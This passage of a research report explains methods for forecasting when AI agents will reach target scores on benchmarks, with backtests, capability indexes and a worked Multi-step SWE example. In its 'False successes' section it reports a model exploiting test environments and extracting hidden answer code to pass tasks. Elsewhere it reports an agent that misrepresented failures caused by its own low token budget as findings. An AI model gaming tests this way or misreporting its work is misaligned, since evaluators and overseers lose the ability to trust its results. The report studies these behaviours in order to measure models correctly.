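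Suppose the best Elo rating rises by 10 points a month, and every 60 points add 1 to the log-odds of success on the target set. Raising the score from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the log-odds, which takes 132 Elo points, or about 13 months.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is still a sigmoid in x. A two-step forecast therefore has the same shape as a direct one, but it can use more data, such as the results of weaker models and the ratings of models that nobody has run on the target set.

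### What the backtest found

Apollo Research tested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, using six benchmarks that included mathematics, science and instruction following. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The errors below cover only frontier models and are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

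| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Release date → PC-1 → score | 8.2 |
| Release date → Elo → score | 9.5 |
| Training compute → PC-1 → score | 10.5 |
| Training compute → score | 11.9 |
| Release date → score | 12.5 |
| Training compute → Elo → score | 19.7 |

Forecasts from the release date had about a quarter less error when they used Elo, a measure of general ability, as an intermediate step, and about a third less when they used PC-1, another such measure. The exact ranking is less certain because each group contained few frontier models.

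The effect of an error this size on the forecast date depends on the target score. In the earlier example, a forecast of 50% that is 8.2 points too low is about two months behind. Near 90%, where the curve is flatter, an error of 8.2 points puts the forecast four months ahead if it is too high and ten months behind if it is too low.

In a separate test, the researchers predicted scores from each new model's actual rating instead of a forecast of it. The typical error was still 8.0 points with Elo and 6.8 with PC-1. This test covered all models, so it is only roughly comparable with the table, but it suggests that much of the error comes from converting general ability into a score on a particular set of tasks.

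The backtest is weak evidence for forecasts about agents. None of the six sets tests agents, and some test periods were as short as two months, over which a forecaster can do well just by knowing the current scores. Apollo Research then used the method to forecast agent scores a year or more ahead, and acknowledges having little evidence about how the method performs over longer periods.

### From a score to a range of dates

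Apollo Research based its agent forecasts on release date and Elo, although PC-1 had done slightly better. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, and many models lack some of the scores needed for PC-1, but almost all have an Elo rating. Elo ratings also have no maximum, whereas PC-1 stops being useful once models saturate the benchmarks it is computed from. But an Elo rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures which answers people prefer, not whether an agent can finish a long task.

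To get the date for a target score y*, the forecaster solves the two equations for x:

x = ((ln(y*/(1 − y*)) − f)/e − d)/c

Apollo Research estimated the uncertainty in the date by bootstrapping. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the original data with replacement, so a data point could appear several times in a sample or not at all. They refitted the curves to each sample and calculated a date from each fit, which gave a probability distribution for the date.

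The distributions had longer tails towards late dates because the calculation divides by the slopes c and e. If the true growth rate in the example is half the estimate, the wait doubles from 12.7 months to 25, but if it is 50% higher, the wait falls only to 8.5 months. With few models, the range can become too wide to be useful. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks for which Apollo Research had scores from eight models, the 95% interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

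Even that range leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bootstrapping shows how much the date depends on which models happen to be in the data, but all 10,000 fits assume that ratings rise in a straight line. Most of the data predates the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Apollo Research warned that these models could improve faster than it forecast.

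### Capability indexes

PC-1 came from earlier work on "observational scaling laws". In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores, and they used a few such components to predict models' performance on agent tasks from their scores on simpler tests. The method requires scores for every model on the same tests, which becomes a problem as old tests saturate and new ones replace them.

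A capability index avoids this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This resembles the item response theory behind METR's curve, but it treats a whole benchmark as one item. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

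The estimated capability of the best models grew by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A forecaster can convert this rate into a date for any benchmark with a known slope, α_b. Going from 50% to 90% takes 2.2/α_b units of capability, which is one year of growth if α_b is 4 and two years if α_b is 2.

Epoch AI now publishes the index as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also publishes a fitted curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. A forecaster can first predict the ECI of future models, then use the curve to predict their scores on the benchmark.

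The index measures trends more precisely than it measures single models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI of 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. The two models that define the scale are 20 points and almost 14 months apart, so the six-point interval corresponds to about four months of progress.

A general index can also miss what matters for a particular task set. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have nearly the same ECI, but METR's estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 1.5 times as long, though with wide margins of error. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that extrapolating a task set's own scores directly may be better if there are enough of them and the set depends on a specialised skill.

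One response is to use several indexes. Epoch AI calculates separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides general ability into four parts, one of which covers agents. On that part, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled human generalist around the summer of 2026. But four of ten runs of the fitting program reached a different solution, which moved the estimated dates for passing human levels by a few months to years. More detailed indexes need more data, and results for agents are still sparse.

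### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A forecast from an index depends on the period used for the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a break in April 2024, when the growth of the best models' capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, the best models would take about 19 months to go from 50% to 90% at the old rate and about 10 at the new one. It also finds that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

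Such a break is difficult to recognise while it is happening. In simulations with moderate noise, the researchers' method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that the 2024 acceleration is real. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. The index may therefore have risen faster partly because the tests changed, though Lewis considers the evidence for this far from conclusive.

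Lewis also objects to the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, but only because the researchers chose a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. Fithian makes a milder objection, that the index is harder to interpret than METR's hours, though it can combine many benchmarks.

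This objection is most serious for claims about how much better one model is than another. A forecaster who only wants a future score converts the index back into a score at the end, so the choice of units cancels out. The choice of curve still has some effect on the forecast, because progress that is a straight line on one scale is curved on another. This effect should be small over a few months and grow with the length of the forecast.

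### Extrapolating RE-Bench to saturation

One of the best-known forecasts of this kind was part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two models in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when AI could replace the best programmers at an AI company. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons, and the other started from a forecast of when agents would saturate RE-Bench.

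On RE-Bench, a score of 1 corresponds to an expert's solution, and agents can score higher, for example by making a program run faster. The typical person scored 0.66 after eight hours. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the best of several attempts, scored about 0.6 on the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic considered suitable. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of the human attempts.

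Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. RE-Bench's creators had estimated a maximum score for each task, and these averaged 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the curve's ceiling, the score at which it levels off, from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with about two thirds of the values between 1.75 and 2.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 during 2026, and changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by around half a year.

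The interval around that date reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, so the forecasters replaced it with intervals based on their own judgement. They thought the curve rose slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Jurkovic gave an 80% interval from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland and a group of professional forecasters gave one from September 2025 to January 2031.

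In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected to many parts of the forecast, including the use of personal judgement instead of the fitted date. The forecasters defended such adjustments and, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, conceded a few mistakes but disagreed with most of the criticism.

Some adjustment by judgement seems justified, since the curve's interval didn't account for the small number of scores or the chance that progress would change pace. But adjustment also makes it harder to learn from a wrong forecast, because readers need to know what the curve alone predicted to tell whether the curve or the adjustment caused the error. Lifland and Jurkovic published both the curve's prediction and their adjusted forecast.

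Saturating RE-Bench was only the first step in their model. They expected agents that had done so to still have trouble with very large programs and with work that lacks automatic feedback. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates were three months to overcome the first problem and six months to overcome the second. The model also included several other gaps.

### Standard time-series methods

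Economists and statisticians have many other ways to extend a series of numbers. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared several of them on language models' scores, but they kept each model fixed and predicted its scores on newer test questions. For example, they used a model's accuracy on patents from earlier years to predict its accuracy on the next year's patents.

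The researchers tested 19 versions of publicly available models on 12 sets of dated questions and analysed published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. The simplest forecasting methods were to average all earlier scores or to repeat the latest one (persistence). Exponential smoothing averages the earlier scores but gives recent ones more weight. A damped trend extends recent growth but lets it fade. ARIMA is a family of statistical models that predict each value from previous values and forecast errors, and Chronos-2 is an AI model trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

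| Method | Average error, next year (points) | Average error, next month (points) | Average error, next month on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Damped trend | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| ARIMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

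Every method beat the plain average, but the more complex ones were little or no better than persistence in the yearly forecasts and on LiveCodeBench. The linear trend did clearly worse than persistence in the yearly forecasts, probably because a line through a few noisy scores exaggerates random changes.

This ranking does not hold for the best scores of successive models, which trend strongly upward. Persistence would predict that no unsolved set is ever solved. But it is a useful baseline for short periods, when few new models appear. Apollo Research did not include it among its six methods, so its backtest does not show how much the methods improve on assuming no change over two months.

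The results of Thomas and colleagues matter more directly for task sets that add new tasks over time. The same model can score differently on this year's tasks than on last year's, so changes in scores over time can reflect changes in both the models and the tasks. A forecaster can separate the two by running an older model on the new tasks. Suppose the model that scored 20% eight months ago scores only 15% on the current tasks, where the newest model scores 50%. Then the models have improved faster than the published scores suggest. If the tasks get no harder, the best score will reach 90% in about 10 months instead of 12.7.

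## What the failures of current models show

When every score is zero, as is common on new and very hard task sets, a forecaster has no trend to extend and has to work out how much the failures rule out and what caused them. The causes also matter on sets where agents already score well, because a larger budget will prevent some of the remaining failures, but no model will ever avoid others.

### What a score of zero rules out

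The highest solve rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures in a row is the one at which an agent fails all n attempts 5% of the time:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 failures, p_max is 5.8%, so an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of 17 could plausibly fail all 50 times. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same value.

This only works if the attempts are independent. Suppose the 50 attempts consist of ten at each of five tasks, drawn at random from a larger set. If the agent either always or never solves a given task, repeated attempts add no information, and the evaluator has only five independent observations. The upper bound on the average solve rate for the larger set is then 45%.

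In log-odds, a success rate of 5.8% is −2.8 and a rate of zero is minus infinity. Fifty failures therefore place the agent somewhere below −2.8, which leaves a forecaster without a starting point or a slope. The forecaster could borrow a slope from another set of tasks, such as the earlier example in which the odds of success grew fourfold in eight months. At that pace, an agent with a true success rate of 5.8% would reach 90% in 29 months, one at 0.1% in 53 months, and one at 0.001% in 79 months. The forecaster can therefore estimate an earliest date, which depends on the borrowed pace, but not a latest one.

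### Failures caused by the test

Some failures disappear when the evaluator gives the agent more tokens. AISI has six cyber tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the cap, so a better model can also avoid this kind of failure by using tokens more efficiently.

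A forecaster who mistakes failures caused by a small token budget for a missing ability will predict a date that is too late. AI agents can make the same mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

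The scaffold can matter just as much. One model from 2024 scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and about 62% with another. The better scaffold removed at least 43% of the failures (29 of every 67) without a change to the model. In log-odds, the difference is 1.2, or about seven months of progress at the borrowed pace. If the first score in a trend comes from the weaker scaffold and the next from the stronger, a forecaster will mistake the scaffold's gain for seven months of progress in the models.

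Other failures are permanent because the task is broken. When METR (2026) revised its original suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, almost a third of the suite in total. It generally did so because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit the task, so not all of these tasks were impossible to solve. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI graded one task set as verified and three as flawed in October 2026, and four others did not come with enough information for a verdict.

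Forecasters can estimate the share of broken tasks, and so the ceiling on the score, by checking the tasks that no model has solved. Suppose a set has 100 tasks, 20 of them unsolved, and an expert examines 10 of the 20 and finds 4 broken. The best estimate is 8 broken tasks and a ceiling of 92%. But the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 13, which puts the ceiling between 87% and 96%. Since that range leaves open whether a score of 90% is possible, it would be worth paying the expert to check the other 10.

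If none of these causes applies, the agent probably lacks an ability, and only a better model will help. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. A success like this proves that the task was not broken and makes it more likely that earlier models lacked an ability, though they could also have been unlucky or short of tokens.

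### How evaluators find the cause

To find out why an agent failed, evaluators read its transcript, a record of the agent's commands, their results and usually its written reasoning. They can then test their explanation by changing one thing and running the agent again.

| Cause | Typical signs in the transcript | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Budget too small | The run ends while the agent is still making progress | Raise the token limit |
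| Weak scaffold | Commands time out, or the agent loses earlier instructions or files | Run the same model in another scaffold |
| Broken task | The grader rejects correct work, or every agent looks for the same missing file | Ask an expert to solve the task |
| Missing ability | The agent has no technical trouble but makes the same mistake in every attempt | Check whether the failure survives the other three tests |

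METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses among several scaffolds and makes changes to remove spurious failures. It then runs the agent about a thousand times on a separate set of tasks and checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks down or the tasks themselves need repair.

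It's unclear how reliably evaluators identify causes from transcripts. METR describes its checks without giving an error rate, and many failures have more than one cause. If an agent spends most of its tokens on a hopeless approach and then runs out, one reader might blame the budget and another the agent's judgment. Rerunning the agent is more reliable than reading transcripts, because a failure that disappears with a larger budget was at least partly caused by the budget. But reruns are more expensive, especially if each lasts many hours.

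Transcripts also don't show problems that the agent didn't get far enough to meet. Suppose a task has two difficult parts, A and then B, and the agent has a 50% chance of failing at each. It solves the task in 25% of attempts. In the transcripts, half of the attempts fail at A and a quarter fail at B. Removing the failures at A would raise the solve rate only to 50%, because half of the attempts that used to fail at A would then fail at B. A forecaster might predict 75% by assuming that all of those attempts would succeed.

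### Forecasting from the kinds of failure

*Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, suggests forecasting directly from the causes of failure. Experts, language models or both would read transcripts from many task sets and record how often each agent failed in ways such as giving up on the goal, handling conflicting information badly, using tools incorrectly or losing track of earlier context. The forecaster would then fit a trend to each failure rate across successive frontier models and combine the trends into a forecast of overall performance, using weights from principal component analysis, the technique behind PC-1.

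Tracking each type of failure separately lets the forecaster see why a score is rising. For example, if tool errors fall from 30% of attempts to 5% while bad judgment stays at 20%, the average score rises quickly, but tool errors can fall by only 5 more percentage points. A forecast based only on the trend in the average score would not account for this limit.

The proposal lists several problems with its own approach. It's hard to automate the labelling and to decide how finely to divide the categories. Current agents do badly in most categories, which may leave little variation to learn from. Abilities also interact, so an agent that becomes more persistent could become less creative. Developers may also train the next model much harder on some abilities than on others, which would break the trends.

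The proposal would test the idea by having people check a random sample of the automatic labels, measuring how often the checkers agree, and registering predictions before new models appear. These tests are sensible, but the proposal has no results yet. The hidden failures described above would also distort its trends, since the recorded rate of failures at B can rise just because the agent has become better at A. Forecasters could reduce this problem by counting failures at each part of the task only among the attempts that reached it.

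### False successes

An agent can also pass a task without solving it as intended. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold, though it notes that prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often models cheat.

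METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR reported that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Three succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and three fail.

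| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

In log-odds, the gap between the first and last rows is 1.7, or almost ten months of progress at the borrowed pace. Counting the runs that used the exploit as successes is clearly wrong for anyone who needs the work done. Counting them as failures may underestimate the agent, since it might have found an honest solution if the exploit had been unavailable. Leaving them out assumes the agent would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others, which is too generous if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. The best solution is to repair the task and rerun it. A forecaster who can't should report the 30% and 50% figures together.

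Honest work can also pass automatic tests and still be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers examined one agent attempt at each of 18 tasks from two large open-source programs and asked whether the project could accept the change without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote working code that couldn't easily be used without changes, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. Those agents date from early 2025, and 18 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a forecast based on automatic scores would have been too optimistic about when agents could deliver finished work.

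### Tasks that require judgment

Some failures have persisted while scores rose quickly elsewhere. In June, Mythos 5 still sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions in difficult software tasks. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the most capable models inside four AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker when they had to make strategic judgments, act stealthily or anticipate an opponent.

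In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people did.

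However, METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since none of the models' evaluations were useful. If METR had only counted useful evaluations, a forecaster would have seen no progress. The ratings show improvement over the year, but two ratings on a verbal scale are not enough to estimate when a model will first design a useful evaluation.

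### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Each task has a rubric that lists the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. In October 2026, it gave 11 tasks to six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

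All of those outputs would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted them. Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. They generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

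Hong repeated the test in November with newer models. Six fell short of the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. A forecaster who used only the index would have had no warning that the best models still fell short.

Current models look slightly less capable than they are because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If evaluators remove each task once an agent can do it, every model will always fail the tasks that remain. Forecasters should keep the removed tasks in their records and count them as solved.

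### The case for a lasting gap

One reason to expect a lasting gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have deliberately targeted. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

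Most of the tests also favour work that can be checked automatically, because automatic scoring reduces the need for value judgments, as METR acknowledges in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If both the training and the tests favour such work, rising scores are weak evidence of progress on work that is harder to check.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest that agents' success depends on the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

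Naam's comparison implies that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes. On METR's curve with a β of 1, an agent that solves 46% of three-hour tasks should solve 80% of tasks that take roughly 40 minutes. If both figures describe similar agents, the success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. That would happen if agents nearly always succeeded at some kinds of work and nearly always failed at others, whatever the length. A forecast based only on task length would then be wrong for both kinds.

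### The case for a delay

The same failures could be an early stage of progress that agents have already made in other fields. Epoch AI's standard requires an agent to meet every item in the rubric, so success rates could rise as suddenly as they do on long tasks. If a rubric has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten in 1.3% of attempts. Suppose the rate for each requirement was 35% a year earlier and keeps rising at the same pace in log-odds. It would reach about 87% after one more year and 96% after two, and the share of attempts that meet all ten would rise from 1.3% to 23% and then 64%.

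Some direct evidence supports this view. METR's ratings for designing evaluations improved within a year, and Epoch AI has already handed part of its chart-making to an agent. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job and found that AI failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that it would no longer do so by the end of the decade. METR had also found that agents improved at a similar rate on its messier and tidier tasks, though even the messier ones were scored automatically.

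Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. He welcomed the new tests but called for much more work before drawing conclusions. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. This is because people have to grade the work, and they may disagree or change their standards as they get used to better models.

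The improvement in METR's ratings makes a permanent barrier less likely, but it doesn't show that judgment is improving as fast as coding. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the delay between agents solving coding tasks and solving tasks that require judgment will keep growing.

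Scores for individual requirements would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose nine of the ten requirements in a rubric improve to nearly 100%, while agents keep meeting the tenth only 5% of the time because it requires good judgment. The average score will rise from 65% to about 90%, but agents will complete at most 5% of the tasks. A forecaster who looks only at the average would expect complete solutions soon, even though the scores on the tenth requirement give no reason to expect them.

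## Combining the estimates into a forecast: a worked example

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on Multi-step SWE, a set of long programming tasks that agents still fail most of the time. They recorded completed steps as well as completed tasks, so a forecaster can apply several methods to the same results and see how far their forecast dates differ.

### The task set

The set contains 69 tasks with 574 steps in total. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one program, and each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it one release at a time to version 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left behind, so early mistakes carry forward. Some first steps are very large. For example, the reference solution for the first version of a PHP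 interpreter has about 37,000 lines.

A program grades each step and usually re-tests what earlier steps built. An attempt solves a task only if it passes every step. An agent that fails a step still goes on to the next one, and its later steps count towards the share of steps passed.

Each model made four attempts per task, or 276 in total, in a standard scaffold such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

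| Model | Release in 2026 | Solve rate | pass@4 | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by 2 September | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by 27 October | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
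| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | – | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | – | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |

Every model failed every attempt at 38 of the 69 tasks. On the others, the models differed in consistency. Gemini 4 Argon solved 19 tasks at least once, two more than Fable 5.1, but it succeeded in only 28 attempts, compared with 49 for Fable 5.1.

The tasks fall into four families. In optimisation tasks, the agent has to speed up a library more than the reference solution does, without changing the library's output. Feature tasks follow the release history of a real project. Version upgrades take a language, protocol or tool through successive specifications, and migrations move an old program to newer frameworks. The last column of the table below gives the constant success rate per step that would produce Opus 5.5's solve rate on a task of average length.

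| Family | Tasks | Average steps | Solve rate, all models | Solve rate, Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | 6.3 | 15.0% | 34.7% | 84% |
| Migration | 13 | 8.5 | 13.9% | 19.2% | 82% |
| Feature implementation | 18 | 10.8 | 5.1% | 12.5% | 82% |
| Version upgrade | 20 | 7.8 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 73% |

For Opus 5.5, the steps of feature tasks seem no harder than those of migrations, but it solves fewer feature tasks because they are longer. Version upgrades are harder at each step, and no model succeeded in more than 8.8% of its attempts at them. Sixteen of the 20 upgrades are among the 38 unsolved tasks. An agent that solved every task except the upgrades would score 71%. To reach 90%, it would also have to succeed in about two thirds of its attempts at upgrades.

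### The target and the set's own trend

Zeng and colleagues do not make a forecast, so the one below is this report's own illustration. The target is for a publicly available model to reach a mean solve rate of 90% on the current 69 tasks, with four attempts per task, a standard scaffold and the same time limits. That requires 249 successes in 276 attempts, compared with 51 for Opus 5.5. METR's method would require data on how long humans take to complete these tasks, which Zeng and colleagues do not provide.

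The models are too close together in time to extend the trend in the best score, which would otherwise be the obvious first step. Ruby on Rails (2026) published test results for Fable 5.1 on 2 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the next day (Franzen, 2026), and Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Of the models with known dates, only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 set a new best score, about three weeks apart.

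Opus 5.5 had 51 successes and Fable 5.1 had 49, so the trend is based on a difference of only two. Extrapolating it implies that agents will reach 90% in about four years. The extrapolated score would reach 90% in 1.4 years if Opus 5.5 had four more successes, and would never reach it if Opus 5.5 had two fewer and tied with Fable 5.1.

Release order is also a poor guide to ability in this group. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, at a lower cost than Opus 5. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price. A flat trend across such releases is weak evidence about how the next flagship model will perform.

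### Borrowing a rate of progress

The alternative is to borrow a rate from similar task sets. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists scores on four sets of coding tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), 69 days before GPT-6 Astra.

| Task set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
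| Terminal-Bench 4 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.37 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 47.5% | 53.3% | 0.10 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 89.9% | 0.05 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.03 |

The same two models give rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode that differ by a factor of 12. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 rate is probably too low, because the models may be close to that set's ceiling. The FrontierCode rate is similar over a longer period. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 43.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% five months later, a gain of 0.09 a month.

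Progress can also be much faster than any of these rates. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version. That is a gain of about 1.0 in log-odds a month, although the revision may explain some of it. At that pace, Multi-step SWE would reach 90% in January 2027.

Scores also rise in jumps. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the best score on APEX-SWE, another set of software tasks, went from 45.3% to 65.5% with one release. That is a rise of 0.83 in log-odds. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score fell to 54.8% when Anthropic re-released it with a stricter safety classifier. A constant monthly rate averages over such events, so a forecast based on it can be off by months even if the rate is right in the long run.

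A general measure of coding ability would not solve the problem either. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Grok 4.7 scored 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%, but on Multi-step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on about seven times as many attempts as Grok 4.7.

### Three estimates of the remaining distance

The forecaster also needs to know how much the models still have to improve. The simplest measure is the solve rate. Going from 18.5% to 90% is an increase of 3.7 in log-odds.

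The second estimate uses steps. Multiplying the raw success rates for each step would make this estimate far too low. In one 14-step task, the agent builds a tool for the Ethereum blockchain and updates it through 14 versions of the network's rules. Between 3 and 16 of the 36 attempts by all the models passed each step. The product of those 14 rates is about one in 31 million, but three attempts solved the whole task because the same few attempts passed step after step. Across the whole set of tasks, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

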